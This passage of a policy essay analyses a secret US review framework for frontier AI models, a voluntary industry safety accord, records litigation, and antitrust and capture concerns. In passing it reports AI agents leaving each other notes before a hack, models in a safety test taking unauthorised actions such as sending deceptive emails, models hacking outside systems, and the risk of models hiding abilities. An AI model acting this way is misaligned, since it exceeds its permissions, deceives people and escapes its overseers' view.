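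The limit on employees' use addresses what companies do with a model before they sell it, which many other proposals ignore. But it lasts only as long as the review, which comes late. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face hack to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model could not complete their security tasks and began leaving each other notes. A check on models ready for launch would probably have come after that.

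The high-security environment is easier to justify, because government testers can cause accidents too. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

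Leaving out open models could help or harm the companies that make them. Nolan notes that these companies escape the review and may catch up more easily, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with an informal government seal. The framework also does not cover the open models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though an American scheme that relies on consent could hardly have reached those Chinese companies. The omission is harder to justify on safety grounds for American open models, because their developers cannot recall them after publication and only a review before release could prevent harm.

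Officials mostly left smaller developers out of the discussions as well. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The organisations argued that secrecy strengthens the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

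### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release documents anyone requests unless an exemption applies. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in October the White House's cyber policy office told the group by letter that it would withhold 30 records, including the seven-page framework. The Information saw the letter and reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

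The government has therefore been less open than it was in 2023, when the White House kept the drafts of its voluntary commitments private but published the final text. The EU code and California's law are also public. Developers that weren't at the August meeting cannot read the framework, and neither can customers or, as far as outsiders can tell, most members of Congress.

The Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts of a document. Officials could black out a technical threshold and still publish the definition of a covered model, the review period, and the duties of the agencies and the company.

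### The accord of 29 September

The companies' next agreement with the White House was public and much vaguer. Trump met AI executives there on 29 September and that day posted the result on his social network, calling it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The name reflects an order he also signed that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official language, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so press reports use both titles. Its text takes up one page and the signatures another.

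Six companies signed: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the first group in 2023, did not. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text from the news agency ANI. It describes four layers of oversight:

| Layer | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. Watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking. | Company staff |
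| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Company staff |
| Outside assessment | Judge independently whether the controls work | An auditor or evaluator that the company engages |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Independent directors |

ANI's report describes what the companies "must" do, but the accord itself uses the weaker "should implement". The signatories were firmer at the end, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would be breaking a public promise, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the company would face no stated consequences.

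Ordinary law might still apply. A company that advertises an audit it never carried out could be deceiving its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and left out the FTC.

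The layers resemble the way banks manage risk, with one team running the controls, another checking them and an auditor checking both. The board committee looks like the most useful addition. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to withhold information from directors who hear directly from safety staff and auditors. But directors are more independent at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the board.

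The accord's outside assessment has the weakness that Duflo and her colleagues found in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false results. Under the accord, companies also engage their own auditors, and it sets no test of independence and no timetable. The auditors report to the board committee and have no duty to tell the government or the public what they found. Google's plan for an industry regulator would at least have sent audit reports to an outside body.

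Even so, the accord contains a promise of outside audits, a requirement that California's legislators removed from their bill in 2025 because of industry opposition. Five companies covered by California's law made this promise voluntarily a year later, after hacking incidents at three of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

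California could also make the promise enforceable by accident. If a company writes the accord's audits into the safety framework that state law requires and then skips them, the state could fine it. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave the audits out of its framework.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which left room for either view.

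### The Senate bill blocked that day

On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection can block such a request. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who wants an AI sandbox for the whole economy, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

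The timing doesn't support the conclusion that the accord killed the bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning, before the signing, that negotiations between senators from both parties had stalled. Unanimous consent is also a poor test of support, because one senator can block a bill that the other 99 support. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that agreement was elusive.

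The accord may still make it easier to do nothing later. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. But the charge that the accord displaced a law is so far unproven, as is the same charge against the promises of 2023.

### The dispute over coordinated slowing

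The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Meetings between competitors carry antitrust risk, and the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

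The subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. American courts also protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law. An actual deal to slow development would be much riskier, because customers pay for better models and competitors who agree to hold back a product are acting as a cartel.

Good intentions would be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety. The president's approval might not help either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the court held that officials' informal tolerance of an illegal scheme did not give the companies immunity. The accord carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to pause because it asks for monitoring and audits and doesn't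 limit how fast companies develop AI.

The problem is serious for companies that promise to pause only if their competitors do, because they may need to talk to each other to keep that promise, and those talks may be illegal. An exemption would solve this, but it would also remove a protection against collusion in an industry with very few leading companies. Zephyr Teachout saw this danger in the companies' requests. It seems better for regulators to issue guidance on which safety information companies may share, while keeping the ban on dividing markets and fixing prices. A statute that required every developer to slow down under the same conditions would work better still, because companies would not need an agreement with each other.

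### The defence and its critics

Defenders of the administration's approach can point to its speed. Officials finished the framework within 60 days, while California needed a year to replace a vetoed bill and Congress has passed nothing. The companies can revise their standards at their regular meetings as models improve, without waiting for a legislature.

There are also good reasons for classifying the NSA's benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to hide an ability. A foreign government that read the tests would learn which abilities American officials fear most.

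The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord for a different reason. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Trump made the practical argument, telling reporters that models are so complex that it is hard for outsiders to examine them. His own policy contradicts this, since the accord asks outside evaluators to examine the companies' controls and the June order has the NSA measure the models themselves.

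The critics come from opposite political directions and object to different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks secrecy leaves the public unprotected. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about the government's power over companies. He told Nolan's readers to expect something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy, and called it a "de facto licensing regime". Publishing the rules would partly address both complaints.

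Others object to who is in charge. Trahan, who sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency open to public scrutiny to oversee frontier AI. The administration has since moved the other way. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks reducing AI's harms requires strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

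### Capture, secrecy or pressure

Accusations of capture rest mainly on who had access. The three developers that edited the draft are among those with the most at stake in the rules, and officials largely excluded smaller competitors. The signed order also moved the length of the review closer to what the industry had requested. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, showing capture would still require knowing what the three companies changed in July, but outsiders cannot compare the versions. With the EU code, campaigners could compare lobbying papers with published drafts.

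The reported terms apply to closed frontier models, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took on a review that many of their smaller competitors avoid. These do not look like rules that the largest developers would write to keep rivals out. An entry barrier could still develop if buyers began to insist on reviewed models. A federal purchasing rule that favoured reviewed models would be good evidence of such a barrier, as would a customer saying that a developer lost a contract because its model had not been reviewed.

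Corrosive capture is a more plausible suspicion, since a light voluntary scheme suits companies that fear a strict law. But the accord did little to shift Trump's policy, because he already opposed new AI rules. An administration that agreed with an industry from the start may govern badly without having been captured. The News International also noted voters' growing concern about AI before the midterm elections, which gave Trump his own reason to announce a safety agreement.

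National security is a good reason to classify the benchmarks but a weak reason to hide the framework. The order treats them as separate tasks, and officials showed the framework to company representatives. They may have limited the meeting to people with security clearance, but that would not explain why they can't publish a redacted version. Secrecy also doesn't explain why even the companies lacked clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk". Vague definitions do give officials more freedom to decide case by case.

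That freedom fits the third explanation, government pressure, which best accounts for the events of June. Commerce took action against Anthropic that the company could not have wanted, and OpenAI limited a release because officials asked. Companies under that kind of pressure have good reason to accept a 30-day review and to call it voluntary. Pressure explains the accord less well, because the accord carries no penalty and the companies do most of its tasks themselves.

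Pressure also does not rule out capture. When officials can withdraw a product under rules nobody else can read, every developer has a strong reason to seek their favor, and officials can reward the ones that cooperate. The companies best placed to win that favor already attend the meetings. Publishing the seven pages, with any technical thresholds blacked out, would show what the government asks of these companies, and publishing the July draft would show what they got changed.
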